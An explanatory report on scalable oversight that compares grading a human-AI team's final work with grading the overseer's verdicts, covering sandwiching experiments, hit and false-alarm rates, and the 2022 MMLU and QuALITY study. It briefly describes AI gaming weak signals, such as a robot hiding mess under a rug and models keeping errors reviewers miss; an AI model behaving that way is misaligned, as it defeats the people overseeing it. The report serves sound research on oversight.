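# Grading the human-AI team's final artifact versus grading the overseer's verdicts

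## What is an oversight experiment, and what can it grade?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on work that the supervisor could not reliably do, or even reliably check, without help. A manager with no legal training who approves a contract drafted by a model is in this position, as is a programmer who has an afternoon to approve ten thousand lines of generated code. Researchers study the problem by putting people in such positions. They choose a task on which somebody else knows what good work looks like, let people attempt it with a model that knows more than they do, and grade the outcome.

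To grade the "outcome" of an oversight experiment, a grader can read the finished work, assess the person's verdicts on the model's output, or test a model after training it on the results. These three grades may differ.

### Why supervision gets hard

The early worry was that overseers would have too little time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates this with a cleaning robot. The real measure of the robot's work is a detailed human evaluation, but that takes too long to repeat after every sweep, so the robot has to learn mostly from quicker signals, such as the owner's answer to "is the room clean?" or the amount of visible dirt. These signals can be misleading, because a robot that hides the mess under the rug leaves no visible dirt. The owner can tell a clean room from a dirty one but lacks the time to check thoroughly.

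Later definitions do not assume that more time would let the overseer judge the work. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. More time does not help an overseer who cannot follow the argument. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an oversight method has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under assessment.

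Both versions of the problem are now practical. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of such output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it exceeds expert understanding. They also write that no frontier laboratory has been documented using the scalable oversight methods from the research literature in production. For now, the evidence about those methods comes mostly from experiments.

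An experimenter cannot grade the work by asking participants whether they were satisfied. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a class of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its example of a bad collective judgement is the luminiferous aether, the medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence. On tasks like these, human approval does not show that the work is correct. Training on approval makes this worse, because the model will tend to keep the mistakes that reviewers miss. The experimenter therefore needs a better judge than the overseer, and must not involve that judge until the overseer has finished.

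### Cotra's sandwiching proposal

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed an arrangement of this kind, called sandwiching, in 2021. The experimenter picks a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group then tries to get good work out of the model without help from the more capable group.

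Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a working experimental design and set out its three roles. The non-experts understand the task and want it done well, but they lack some skill or knowledge they would need to do it reliably or to supervise a model that does it. The model has most or all of the necessary skill and knowledge but does not reliably use it. In Cotra's example of medical advice, a language model has been trained on a great deal of medical research, along with a great deal of outdated and plainly wrong writing about medicine, and its answer may draw on either. The experts can judge the work properly and will do so in good faith.

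The experts take no part until the end. Bowman and colleagues bar the non-experts even from using materials that the experts have already written. They do this because a clinical handbook would let a layperson check the model's medical advice, but no such handbook would exist for a model that knew more than every clinician.

In one of Cotra's examples, software engineers first use demonstrations and feedback to train a model to write short functions that solve simple puzzles. People who cannot code then try to match that performance using their own training process. In another, the task is translation between English and French, and the people training the model are fluent in one language and barely know the other. She expected the non-experts to need assistance, for instance from models that explain technical terms or from a procedure that splits a hard question among many people. She also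 wanted tasks with no adequate automatic score, which excludes the board game Go because its rules determine the winner.

Bowman and colleagues describe a full research programme of this sort as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts repeatedly try to align the model, that is, to get it to apply its abilities to the task as they intend. They stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then examine the resulting model and compare it with one they have aligned under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight technique and run the inner loop again. The outer loop ends with a conclusion about whether any technique of the type under study is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often such techniques fail and how much harm the failures are likely to do.

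The goal is to make the experts unnecessary. A technique that works should let people go through the inner loop correctly on the first attempt with nobody there to catch mistakes, because nobody could do that for them with a model better than any available expert. The inner loop ends when the non-experts are convinced, but the experts grade the model, not the non-experts' conviction.

### The artifact, the verdict and the trained model

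The *overseer* is the person who supervises the output of a more capable model. In some experiments a weaker model stands in for the person, which is cheaper and faster. The *artifact* is the human-AI team's finished work, after any editing. The *verdict* is the overseer's stated assessment of something the model produced, which may be a label such as "correct" or "flawed", a rating, or a list of errors. A grader can assess the artifact, the verdict, or the behavior of a model trained on either one.

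Cotra's original test was of the trained model's behaviour. In the coding example, a model trained by non-coders is judged against one trained by engineers. She also described the aim as helping the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements, which could be read as a test of verdicts. But she wanted those judgements as training signals, and the model's behaviour was meant to show whether they were good enough.

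Later researchers mostly graded something easier to obtain. Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design so that participants could talk to a fixed model but not retrain it. The goal became the best performance that person and model could reach together, rather than a model that performs well on its own. They argued that a team's success is nearly as strong evidence as a retrained model's, and that the team's outputs could probably be used to train the model afterwards. The second claim is a reasonable bet about a step they left out, and they acknowledged that the simplification limits what anyone can conclude.

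Other researchers graded the verdict instead of the model. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied debate, a method in which two models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. They measured how often the judge chose correctly and used that accuracy "as a proxy" for the method's value as a training signal. They did not train any debaters, and said they had no direct evidence about debate as a training method.

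*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) is an example of grading the artifact. A user with no software expertise answers simple questions about a website they want, and a model writes the requirements document. The document's grade is the share of the user's intended requirements that it satisfies, regardless of what the user thinks of it. In the larger runs, one language model played the user and another did the grading.

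Which grade matters depends partly on what the oversight is for. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that much of the research uses oversight to produce training signals, whereas after a model's release the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept a single answer. That person's only task is to reach a verdict, but for a laboratory that trains on verdicts, their worth depends on the model that training produces. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes using debate to label answers for training from using it to assist a human or recover the right answer.

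On a multiple-choice question, the difference between artifact and verdict is easy to miss. When an overseer consults a model and picks option B, that choice is both the team's answer and a judgement on the model's answer. A *free-form task* calls for a written answer, such as a plan, a program or a clinical note, which can be partly right. The overseer can judge such an answer and leave it unchanged, or edit it without saying what was wrong.

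Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp when success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, and fuzzy when the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. Writing computer code can be a crisp task even though code is free-form. A free-form artifact may therefore be easy or very hard to grade, and an experimenter who wants a trustworthy reference has reason to start with the easy kind.

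### One report, four responses

Suppose a town council asks a model for a report on replacing the town's water mains. Three of the report's forty factual claims are wrong: the age of the oldest pipes, the amount of water that leaks each year, and the cost of new pipe per metre. The overseer is a council officer who is not an engineer. The expert is a water engineer who has the records and knows about all three errors. The officer can accept the report, flag it as flawed, fix it or rewrite it.

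| The officer... | Grading the artifact | Grading the verdict | Grading a trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| accepts the report | The engineer reads the model's report and finds three errors. | "Correct", about a flawed report, is wrong. | The engineer reads new reports from a model that learned to write more like this one. |
| flags the report | The engineer reads whatever the council receives, which may be the same report with the same errors. | "Flawed" is right. If the officer listed errors, the engineer compares the lists. | The engineer reads new reports from a model that learned to write less like this one. |
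| fixes the report | The engineer reads the edited version, which is sound only if all three errors are gone and no new ones have come in. | The engineer needs the judgement that the officer recorded before editing. | The engineer reads new reports from a model that learned from the edited version. |
| rewrites the report | The engineer reads the officer's text. | The engineer again needs a recorded judgement, because a rewrite alone does not show what the officer thought was wrong. | The engineer reads new reports from a model that learned from the officer's text. |

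In some of these cells, the experimenter needs a rule for grading the artifact even though the verdict "flawed" is correct. If a flag stops the report from going out, there is no artifact, and the experimenter has to decide whether to count that as a failure, a success or a missing value. If the officer corrects two of three errors, the artifact fails an all-or-nothing test but scores better on a graded scale.

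Edits also make the verdict harder to grade, because the grader has to guess it from the changes unless the experimenter asks for it before the editing starts. An officer who changes the leakage figure probably thought the old figure was wrong, but one who shortens a paragraph may not have thought anything in it was wrong.

In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), two staff members reviewed dossiers that an AI agent had compiled on ten scholars. For each finding, the reviewer opened the source and then accepted, edited or rejected the finding. The researchers grouped edits with acceptances because an edited finding still enters the record. They also reported the rate of plain acceptances, because every edit was a correction that somebody had to make. An edit therefore counts in the agent's favour when the question is what ends up in the record,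 but against it when the question is whether the reviewer found a fault.

### Scores and rates

One report gives little evidence about an overseer's skill. Suppose the officer reviews 100 reports, 40 of which contain errors, and edits only the ones she flags. She flags 30 of the 40 flawed reports, which is a *hit rate* of 75%, and 6 of the 60 sound ones, which is a *false-alarm rate* of 10%. Her *verdict score* is the share of all her verdicts that match the engineer's. She was right about 30 flawed reports and 54 sound ones, so her verdict score is 84%.

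Her editing then makes 12 of the 30 flagged flawed reports sound, a *repair rate* of 40%. It also introduces errors into 3 of the 6 flagged sound ones, a *damage rate* of 50%. The *artifact score* is the share of final artifacts that are sound, or their average expert grade if the experimenter uses a scale. The council ends up with 69 sound reports, for an artifact score of 69%: 54 that the officer rightly left alone, 12 that she repaired and 3 that stayed sound after her editing.

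None of these figures shows how the officer reached her decisions. *Deference* means accepting the model's output without an independent reason to think it right. An officer who approves a report because it reads well has deferred, even if every number in it turns out to be correct. Checking the figures against the council's records first would have given her an independent reason. To look for deference, a grader needs the *model-wrong items*, the 40 reports on which the model's own output is flawed, because an officer who approved everything unread would get a perfect score on the other 60.

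## Why do the two scores separate on free-form work?

Finding a fault and correcting it are different tasks. A council officer may notice that the price of new pipe in a report looks too high and still not know the right price. A multiple-choice question makes correction easier because the right answer is among the options, whereas on free-form work she has to supply the right answer herself.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes this division part of a general framework for human oversight. It separates monitoring, where the overseer looks for signs of trouble, from intervention, where she acts on them, for instance by correcting an output. To monitor well, she needs the right information and must notice and interpret it correctly. To intervene well, she needs the authority and skill to act, and an action that will work. The verdict score measures only her monitoring,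 while the artifact score depends on both monitoring and intervention.

For programming agents, skill at fixing a defect is a poor guide to the chance of noticing it. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 212 real tasks where the original developers had introduced a defect that later needed repair. On average, the agents completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they completed the task and avoided the defect only 14.8% of the time. When the researchers described the defects to them, they resolved 91.2% of them. These figures are not verdict scores, because nobody had asked the agents to act as reviewers.

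### Hits and false alarms

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose studying how overseers notice errors with signal detection theory, which psychologists use for decisions such as whether a faint sound was present. The theory separates *sensitivity*, how well a person can tell flawed work from sound work, from *response bias*, how readily she reports an error on given evidence. An overseer who only grows more suspicious will flag more flawed outputs and more sound ones, so her hit rate rises without any gain in sensitivity.

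A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether reviewers are missing errors or rejecting good work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations, each of which either met all of a user's criteria or broke exactly one, and varied how elaborately the recommending assistant described its own checking. Between no description and the most elaborate ones, the reviewers' false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60% and their accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Their hit rate stayed at 99% or more, and their sensitivity, or ability to tell flawed recommendations from good ones, hardly changed. Accuracy fell because they rejected more good recommendations.

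Chen and colleagues also counted "right-reason hits", in which the reviewer rejects a flawed recommendation and names the criterion it breaks. About 98% of hits were of this kind, but the reviewer could always see the evidence against each flawed recommendation. Under a plain verdict score, a reviewer gets full credit for rejecting a report over the wrong sentence, even though that doesn't help whoever has to repair the report.

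In this report, a "hit" is always a flag on a flawed output. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead uses "hit" to mean accepting correct advice from an AI system and "false alarm" to mean accepting incorrect advice, so comparing studies requires checking how each one defines these terms.

### From verdicts to artifacts

Simple arithmetic connects the two scores. Let *p* be the share of the model's outputs that are flawed, *h* the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate, *r* the repair rate and *d* the damage rate. Suppose every output is either sound or flawed, and the overseer edits every output she flags and no others.

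Her verdict is right when she flags a flawed output or passes a sound one, so the verdict score is

*V* = *ph* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*).

A sound output stays sound unless she flags it and then damages it. A flawed output becomes sound only if she flags it and then repairs it. The artifact score is therefore

*T* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *fd*) + *phr*.

With no overseer at all, a share 1 − *p* of the outputs would be sound. Subtracting this from *T* gives the gain from oversight:

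gain = *phr* − (1 − *p*)*fd*.

In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression for a program that checks a language model's claims against chemical databases and has the model correct the ones that fail. For molecular formulas, they measured *p* = 0.22, *h* = 0.82 and *r* = 0.97. With these rates, the expression predicts that 4.5% of formulas will still be wrong after correction, and they observed 4%.

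Subtracting *V* from *T* shows where the scores part:

*T* − *V* = (1 − *p*)*f*(1 − *d*) − *ph*(1 − *r*).

The first term counts harmless false alarms, which are sound outputs that the overseer wrongly flagged but did not spoil when she edited them. They lower the verdict score but don't affect the artifact score. The second term counts flawed outputs that she caught but failed to fix. She gets credit for these verdicts but not for the artifacts. The council officer who reviewed 100 reports had 3 harmless false alarms and 18 failed repairs, so her artifact score of 69% is 15 points below her verdict score of 84%.

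### Why multiple-choice questions hide the difference

Suppose a question has two options, one of them right, and the overseer switches to the other option whenever she flags the model's answer. Switching always corrects a wrong answer, so *r* = 1, and always replaces a right answer with a wrong one, so *d* = 1. Both terms of the difference are then zero, and *T* = *V* whatever the values of *p*, *h* and *f*.

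With three or more options, abandoning a right answer still always produces a wrong one, so *d* stays at 1. But an overseer who correctly rejects option B may go on to pick C when the answer was D. The repair rate can then fall below 1, and

*T* = *V* − *ph*(1 − *r*).

An overseer who knows only that B is wrong and guesses among the other three options has a repair rate of one third. On multiple-choice questions, the artifact score can therefore match the verdict score but never exceed it. On free-form work, *r* and *d* can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so either score can be higher.

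In one condition of *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) effectively tested perfect verdicts by using the answer key to decide when a model should revise. The model retried its wrong answers, up to twice, and never changed its right ones, which fixes *h* at 1, *f* at 0 and the verdict score at 100%. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5 went from 75.8% correct to 89.7%, a repair rate of 57%. On questions from HotpotQA, where the model has to write the answer itself, it went from 26% to 29%, a repair rate of 4%. The HotpotQA sample had only 100 questions and GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so the exact rates matter little now, but the gap between a 100% verdict score and 29% sound artifacts is very large.

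When Huang and colleagues removed the answer key, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions fell to 38.1% after one round of revision. For the score to drop that far, the model must have abandoned at least about half of its right answers. With *d* at 1, each of those changes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

If an experiment records only the work before and after revision, we cannot tell whether the overseer is bad at finding errors or bad at fixing them. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports two rates for models that revise their own answers: the share of right answers that stay right, which is 1 − *fd* in the notation above, and the share of wrong answers that become right, which is *hr*. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, *r* and *d* are 1, so we can get *h* and *f* directly from these rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected 58.8% of its wrong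 answers there, so its hit rate was 58.8%. On grade-school mathematics problems with written answers, it corrected 33.8%, but we cannot tell from the before-and-after figures whether it detected about a third of its errors and fixed them all, or detected all of them and fixed about a third.

### Three overseers

Imagine three overseers who review the work of a model that gets 30% of its outputs wrong. The rates are hypothetical.

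| Overseer | *h* | *f* | *r* | *d* | Verdict score | Artifact score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed: moderate at both jobs | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 74% | 77.6% |
| Finder: spots errors, cannot fix them | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 95% | 72.5% |
| Rewriter: rewrites everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 30% | 87% |

The finder ranks first and the rewriter last on the verdict score, and the order is reversed on the artifact score. Without an overseer, 70% of the outputs would be sound, so the finder's excellent judgement adds only 2.5 points.

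The finder is still useful. Her repair rate is low because she does the repairs herself. If she passed the flagged outputs to someone who could repair 90% of them, with the same damage rate, the artifact score would be 95.3%. The rewriter's artifact score of 87% doesn't show that she can tell good work from bad, because she treats all of it the same way. Her verdict score of 30% is also partly a result of counting every rewrite as a flag instead of recording her judgement beforehand.

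Real reviewers can also catch more errors yet improve the final answers less. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), one language model answers a question, a reviewer accepts or rejects the answer, and the first model revises rejected answers. When the model reviewed its own work, it caught a larger share of errors than any other reviewer but did not significantly improve accuracy. A reviewer from a different model family caught a smaller share but was the only one to improve accuracy significantly. Revision produced a correct answer after 15% of the self-reviewer's rejections and 43% of the other reviewer's.

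The self-reviewer also rejected 18 answers that were already right, or 35% of them. The damage rate was only 17% because the revising model gave the same answer again in 15 of those cases and changed just three, all to wrong answers. If it had changed the answer after every false rejection, accuracy would have ended up lower than with no review. When one party flags and another edits, *r* and *d* therefore measure the two together.

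Polat and colleagues improved error detection without improving accuracy. Their database check caught only 19% of the wrong values that models gave for formation energy, a measure of how stable a material is. They added a second check, which flagged a value if the model gave different values on repeated attempts, and the detection rate rose to 94–95% where the program could read the values. But the new check also flagged 94% of one model's correct values. Unlike the database, it could not supply the correct value, so only 46% of the values it sent back for another try came out right.

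### When editing starts to do harm

Oversight improves the work when *phr* is greater than (1 − *p*)*fd*, that is, when repairs outnumber damage. Rearranged, the break-even share of flawed outputs is

*p*\* = *fd* / (*hr* + *fd*).

The mixed overseer repairs 30% of flawed outputs and damages 2% of sound ones, so she breaks even when 0.02 / 0.32, or 6.25%, of the model's outputs are flawed. Suppose the model improves until only 5% are flawed and her rates stay the same. She now repairs 1.5% of all outputs and damages 1.9%, so the artifact score is 94.6%, compared with 95% without her. This happens because there are fewer flawed outputs to repair and more sound ones to damage.

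The improvement in the model hurts the rewriter most. She breaks even when 11.1% of outputs are flawed, and at 5% her artifact score is 89.5%, more than five points below the unedited model's. The finder exactly breaks even at 5%. The artifact score now ranks the finder first and the rewriter last, as the verdict score does, so whether the two scores disagree depends on how good the model is. An overseer who approves everything unread scores 95% on both.

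This can happen even to careful checkers, and clinicians have made a model's output worse by editing it. Polat and colleagues tried their method on 35 physical constants, all of which two leading models already had right. With *p* at zero, the method could not improve the scores, and they fell to 97.1% and 94.3%. These losses, of one and two constants, are too small to be statistically significant. They occurred because one value in the program's answer key followed an outdated convention, which led the program to flag correct answers. The losses disappeared after the researchers corrected the key.

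The break-even point still applies when the review is repeated. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends Yang and colleagues' accounting to many rounds of revision, assuming that the rates stay constant. The share of flawed outputs then moves towards *p*\* from either side. The mixed overseer would take a model from 70% sound outputs to 77.6% in one round and 82.8% in two, but would never get past 93.75%. If she started with a model at 95%, she would slowly lower it towards 93.75%. These figures are probably optimistic for a human overseer, because the errors she misses the first time are likely to be the ones she finds hardest.

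### Several errors in one output

So far each output has been simply sound or flawed. A long report can usually go wrong in several places, which makes the two scores diverge even when the overseer's skill stays the same. Suppose she notices each error with probability 0.6 and can fix 90% of those she notices, independently of one another. If a flawed report has one error, her hit rate is 60% and her repair rate is 90%.

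If each flawed report instead has three errors, she needs to notice only one to call the report flawed, which she does with probability 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. To make the report sound, she has to notice and fix all three, which she does with probability 0.54³, or 16%. Her repair rate among flagged reports drops to 17%. Longer work therefore makes her appear much better at judging reports and much worse at fixing them.

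On a graded scale, which credits partial repairs, the gain is the share of outputs the overseer flags multiplied by the average change in grade from her edits. But this average can overstate how much an edit helps, because the parts of an answer may depend on one another. Polat and colleagues set 52 tasks in which the final answer depended on a fact that their program could check, such as a molar mass calculated from a molecular formula. Correcting the facts did not significantly change the share of right final answers, which was 83% before and 80% after. The models could still make mistakes in the later arithmetic, which the program did not check. When the researchers added a check on the final quantity, the share rose to 90%.

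### Rates that do not stay put

The arithmetic treats *h*, *f*, *r* and *d* as fixed traits of the overseer, but they also depend on the task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 programmers oversee a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The programmers recognised 30 of 71 such defects through targeted tests or questions and fixed 26 of those 30, so most of the losses came before any repair began. The share of defects they fixed ranged from 8% on a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes to 75% on a billing program that ignored refunds. An average over six such tasks therefore depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the programmers.

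The rates can also depend on *p* itself. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the visible failure and the defect. The second group had six people, so this only hints that success makes overseers relax.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) offers a cleaner case with a language model as the reviewer. The experimenters told it how often the drafts contained errors, and that each check would take three minutes and each missed error would lose ten hours. Under those conditions, checking every line is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 4.5%. In almost every review the model checked either everything or nothing, and it switched near that point. A reviewer like this has a far lower hit rate for a good model than for a poor one, so an experimenter can't measure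 the hit rate *h* when 30% of outputs are flawed and assume it holds at 5%. Planting extra errors to collect data faster may make the overseer more careful in the experiment than it will be in real use.

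## What did the first sandwiching experiment measure?

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment based on Cotra's sandwiching proposal. It was small, and they mainly wanted to find out whether there were tasks that careful people do badly alone but much better with help from an unreliable model.

The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, trained to be helpful. Both tasks used four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists of exam questions, from high-school to professional level, many of which need specialist knowledge. QuALITY tests reading comprehension of stories about 5,000 words long, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model, which had the full text.

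Five people worked on each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. In the assisted part, they could ask the model anything and restart the conversation if they suspected it was sticking to an earlier mistake. They then chose an option, rated their confidence and saw the correct answer.

Revealing the answers to participants departs from sandwiching, because nobody could reveal them to a real overseer. The researchers did it so that participants would learn which ways of questioning the model worked and try more of them. It seems to have had little effect on scores, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

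The researchers excluded one participant from each task for scoring too high. Without the model's help, the person excluded from MMLU scored 84%, while the other four averaged 57%, and the person excluded from QuALITY scored 89%, while the others averaged 49%. Both beat the model's best result, so they were not the non-experts the design requires. Their unassisted scores were also higher than the average for people who had the model's help.

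| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, combined vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best setting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In its best setting, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and a second model picked the most promising attempt. A person with the model scored about 10 points higher than this on both tasks. The lead is imprecise because the model answered the full question sets, while each team answered only 100 questions. A random sample of that size can easily differ in difficulty from the full set by four points.

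### What the grade covered

The scores in the table are artifact scores because they give the share of questions on which the final choice matched the answer key. Scores on multiple-choice questions are usually verdict scores too, but these are not, because there was no single model answer to accept or reject. The interface did not pass the question to the model, and a participant could finish without asking for an overall answer. On one land law question, a participant asked the model to define each legal term in the options before asking which one fitted the case.

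The experiment therefore had no fixed set of items that the model got wrong, so we can't tell from its scores how often participants caught the model's errors or wrongly rejected its correct claims.

The confidence ratings come closest to a verdict, although they concern the participant's own answer and not the model's. With the model's help, average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. This brought confidence closer to accuracy on QuALITY, but on MMLU the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy doubled, from 6 points to 12. The four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU questions, and 81% of those answers were right.

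In one case, a careful participant ended up with a wrong answer. The question was which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 psychology experiment. The participant gave the model each option as a separate true-or-false statement and restarted the conversation each time, a method that others had also found useful. The correct answer was authoritarian leadership, but the model classified that statement as false and the one for democratic leadership as true. The participant had no other source to check this against and chose "democratic".

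### Six limitations

Bowman and colleagues gave six reasons why their results don't show that chatting with a model will be good enough for overseeing stronger ones:

- The questions had unambiguous answers and listed options, and nobody retrained the model on what the participants learned from it. Zhou and colleagues later applied the design to a free-form document.
- Because participants saw the correct answers, they never had to decide for themselves whether their method was reliable enough to use.
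- Chat brings out only what the model will say when asked directly, and the model may know more than that.
- Excluding the two strongest participants made it harder to observe cases where the model's help is useless.
- Participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims and gave confident wrong answers, which rules out the method for high-stakes decisions.
- Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had to some extent trained on this kind of task. Oversight matters most when a model does something unlike its training.

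Later evidence supports the last of these concerns. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) classifies 13.8% of MMLU questions as contaminated, meaning that they could have been in models' training data. Rewording questions lowered the accuracy of six recent models by an average of 7 points, though the paper did not test the 2022 assistant. A model that has memorised an answer can be right without any reasoning for an overseer to assess, so a test built on such questions is easy for the team.

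### "Answer if I know, otherwise defer"

The participants thought that cross-examining the model had helped them. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) analysed the conversation records and proposed a simpler explanation for much of the gain on MMLU.

On MMLU, longer conversations went with worse answers, the opposite of what we might expect if cross-examination were behind the good results. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. Each additional message multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.93, so five more messages would correspond to a drop from a 75% chance of being right to about 68%. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages, and lower when they had restarted the conversation at least once. The pattern also appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

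Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants relied on their own knowledge where they had it and took the model's word for the rest. Some arithmetic shows how much this strategy could achieve. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses among the four options on the rest. Her score without help is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

The unaided MMLU participants scored 57.2%, which gives *k* = 43%. Now suppose she can ask a model that is right with probability *m*, and she accepts its answer whenever she doesn't know her own. If the model does equally well on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't, the team's score is

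*k* + (1 − *k*)*m*.

With the model's direct score of 57.2% as *m*, the predicted score is 75.6%. The real participants scored 75.4%. With the model's best setting, the prediction is about 80%.

The close match is partly luck. People often half-know an answer, and the questions they know are probably easier for the model too, which would lower the predicted score. But the calculation shows that a person can beat the model by 10 points or more even if she can't assess its output at all. It is enough that she and the model know different things and that she knows which questions she can answer. The unaided participants judged this fairly well, with an average confidence of 54% on MMLU and an accuracy of 57%.

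This overseer would also have a respectable hit rate. She overrides the model only when she knows the answer, so she never rejects a correct one, and she catches the 43% of its errors that fall on questions she knows. The average doesn't show that she catches none of the errors on questions she can't answer herself, which are the ones scalable oversight is supposed to help with.

The strategy helps less as the model improves. It adds *k*(1 − *m*) to the model's score, which is 18 points when the model is right 57.2% of the time and 4.3 points when it is right 90% of the time. The 4.3-point figure is probably too high, because a strong model's remaining errors tend to be on questions that most people can't answer either. If she knows the answers to only 5% of those, she adds half a point.

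Her mistakes about what she knows also begin to matter. Suppose she is right 95% of the time when she feels sure. Once the model is right on more than 95% of those same questions, she lowers the score by trusting herself. Leading models may be near this point on exam questions. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* reports that they have scored above 87% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test.

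### How good is the evidence for deference?

The number of messages is a poor measure of how somebody used the model. People send more messages about hard questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong however they use the model. The reported tests pool easy and hard questions, so accuracy may fall as messages increase only because the questions are harder. Cross-examining the model could even have improved accuracy on hard questions while leaving it lower than on easy ones. An experimenter could test this by randomly assigning limits on how many messages participants may send.

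QuALITY is a more serious problem for the explanation, because Recchia and colleagues found no significant relationship there between conversation length and accuracy in either the original data or the replication. They point out that the strategy would have helped little on this task, since participants had no time to read the story and so could rarely know the answer themselves. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the 10-point lead on QuALITY.

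The participants' notes suggest that they instead asked the model to quote the passage that contained the answer, then searched the story for the quotation. Even when the model paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive word that they could look up. A participant who finds the passage has an independent reason to accept the answer and isn't deferring to the model. Participants could do this because the story was on the screen. On MMLU, they could check the model only against their own knowledge and its other replies.

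The combined votes fit this difference between the tasks. Voting helps most when people make different mistakes. On MMLU, it raised the score by 8.8 points among people working alone but only 2.6 among people with the model. On QuALITY, it added 1.4 points without the model and 9.2 with it. We would expect the small gain among assisted MMLU participants if they relied on the same model's answers and so made many of the same mistakes. The evidence is weak because each condition had only four people and the assisted and unassisted questions were different.

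Bowman and colleagues report that the MMLU participants learned to trust the model on facts but to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, so they did not defer blindly. A person who can't solve a problem but knows that the model is bad at arithmetic is still assessing the model, if only crudely. The MMLU results therefore probably came from a mixture of the participants' own knowledge, deference and some scrutiny, and we can't determine the proportions from the artifact score.

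### What happens when people do not know the answers?

Recchia and colleagues then tested people on questions they probably could not answer alone. Each question had two options and came from contract law, evidence law, surgery or Lojban, a constructed language that few people have learned.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions after chatting freely with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They received guidance similar to that in the 2022 experiment. Half of them also saw arguments the model had written for each of the two options. The model alone answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants who didn't see the arguments scored 69%, significantly worse than the model. Those who saw them scored 73%, not significantly different from the model.

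Before talking to the model, participants were right about 55% of the time. With two options per question, we would expect that score if they knew 10% of the answers and guessed the rest. In that case, they would have scored 77.5% by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on all the others. Copying the model's answer every time would have given them 75%, which is more than the group without the arguments scored.

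To improve on a model that answers 75% of two-option questions correctly, an overseer needs a hit rate more than three times her false-alarm rate. If the model is right 90% of the time, the ratio must exceed nine.

Free conversation again made it hard to tell what participants had judged. In 72 conversations, the participant ended up with the right answer even though the model had been wrong when the researchers asked it directly beforehand. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer during the chat, so those participants may have just agreed with it.

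### Twenty minutes of research

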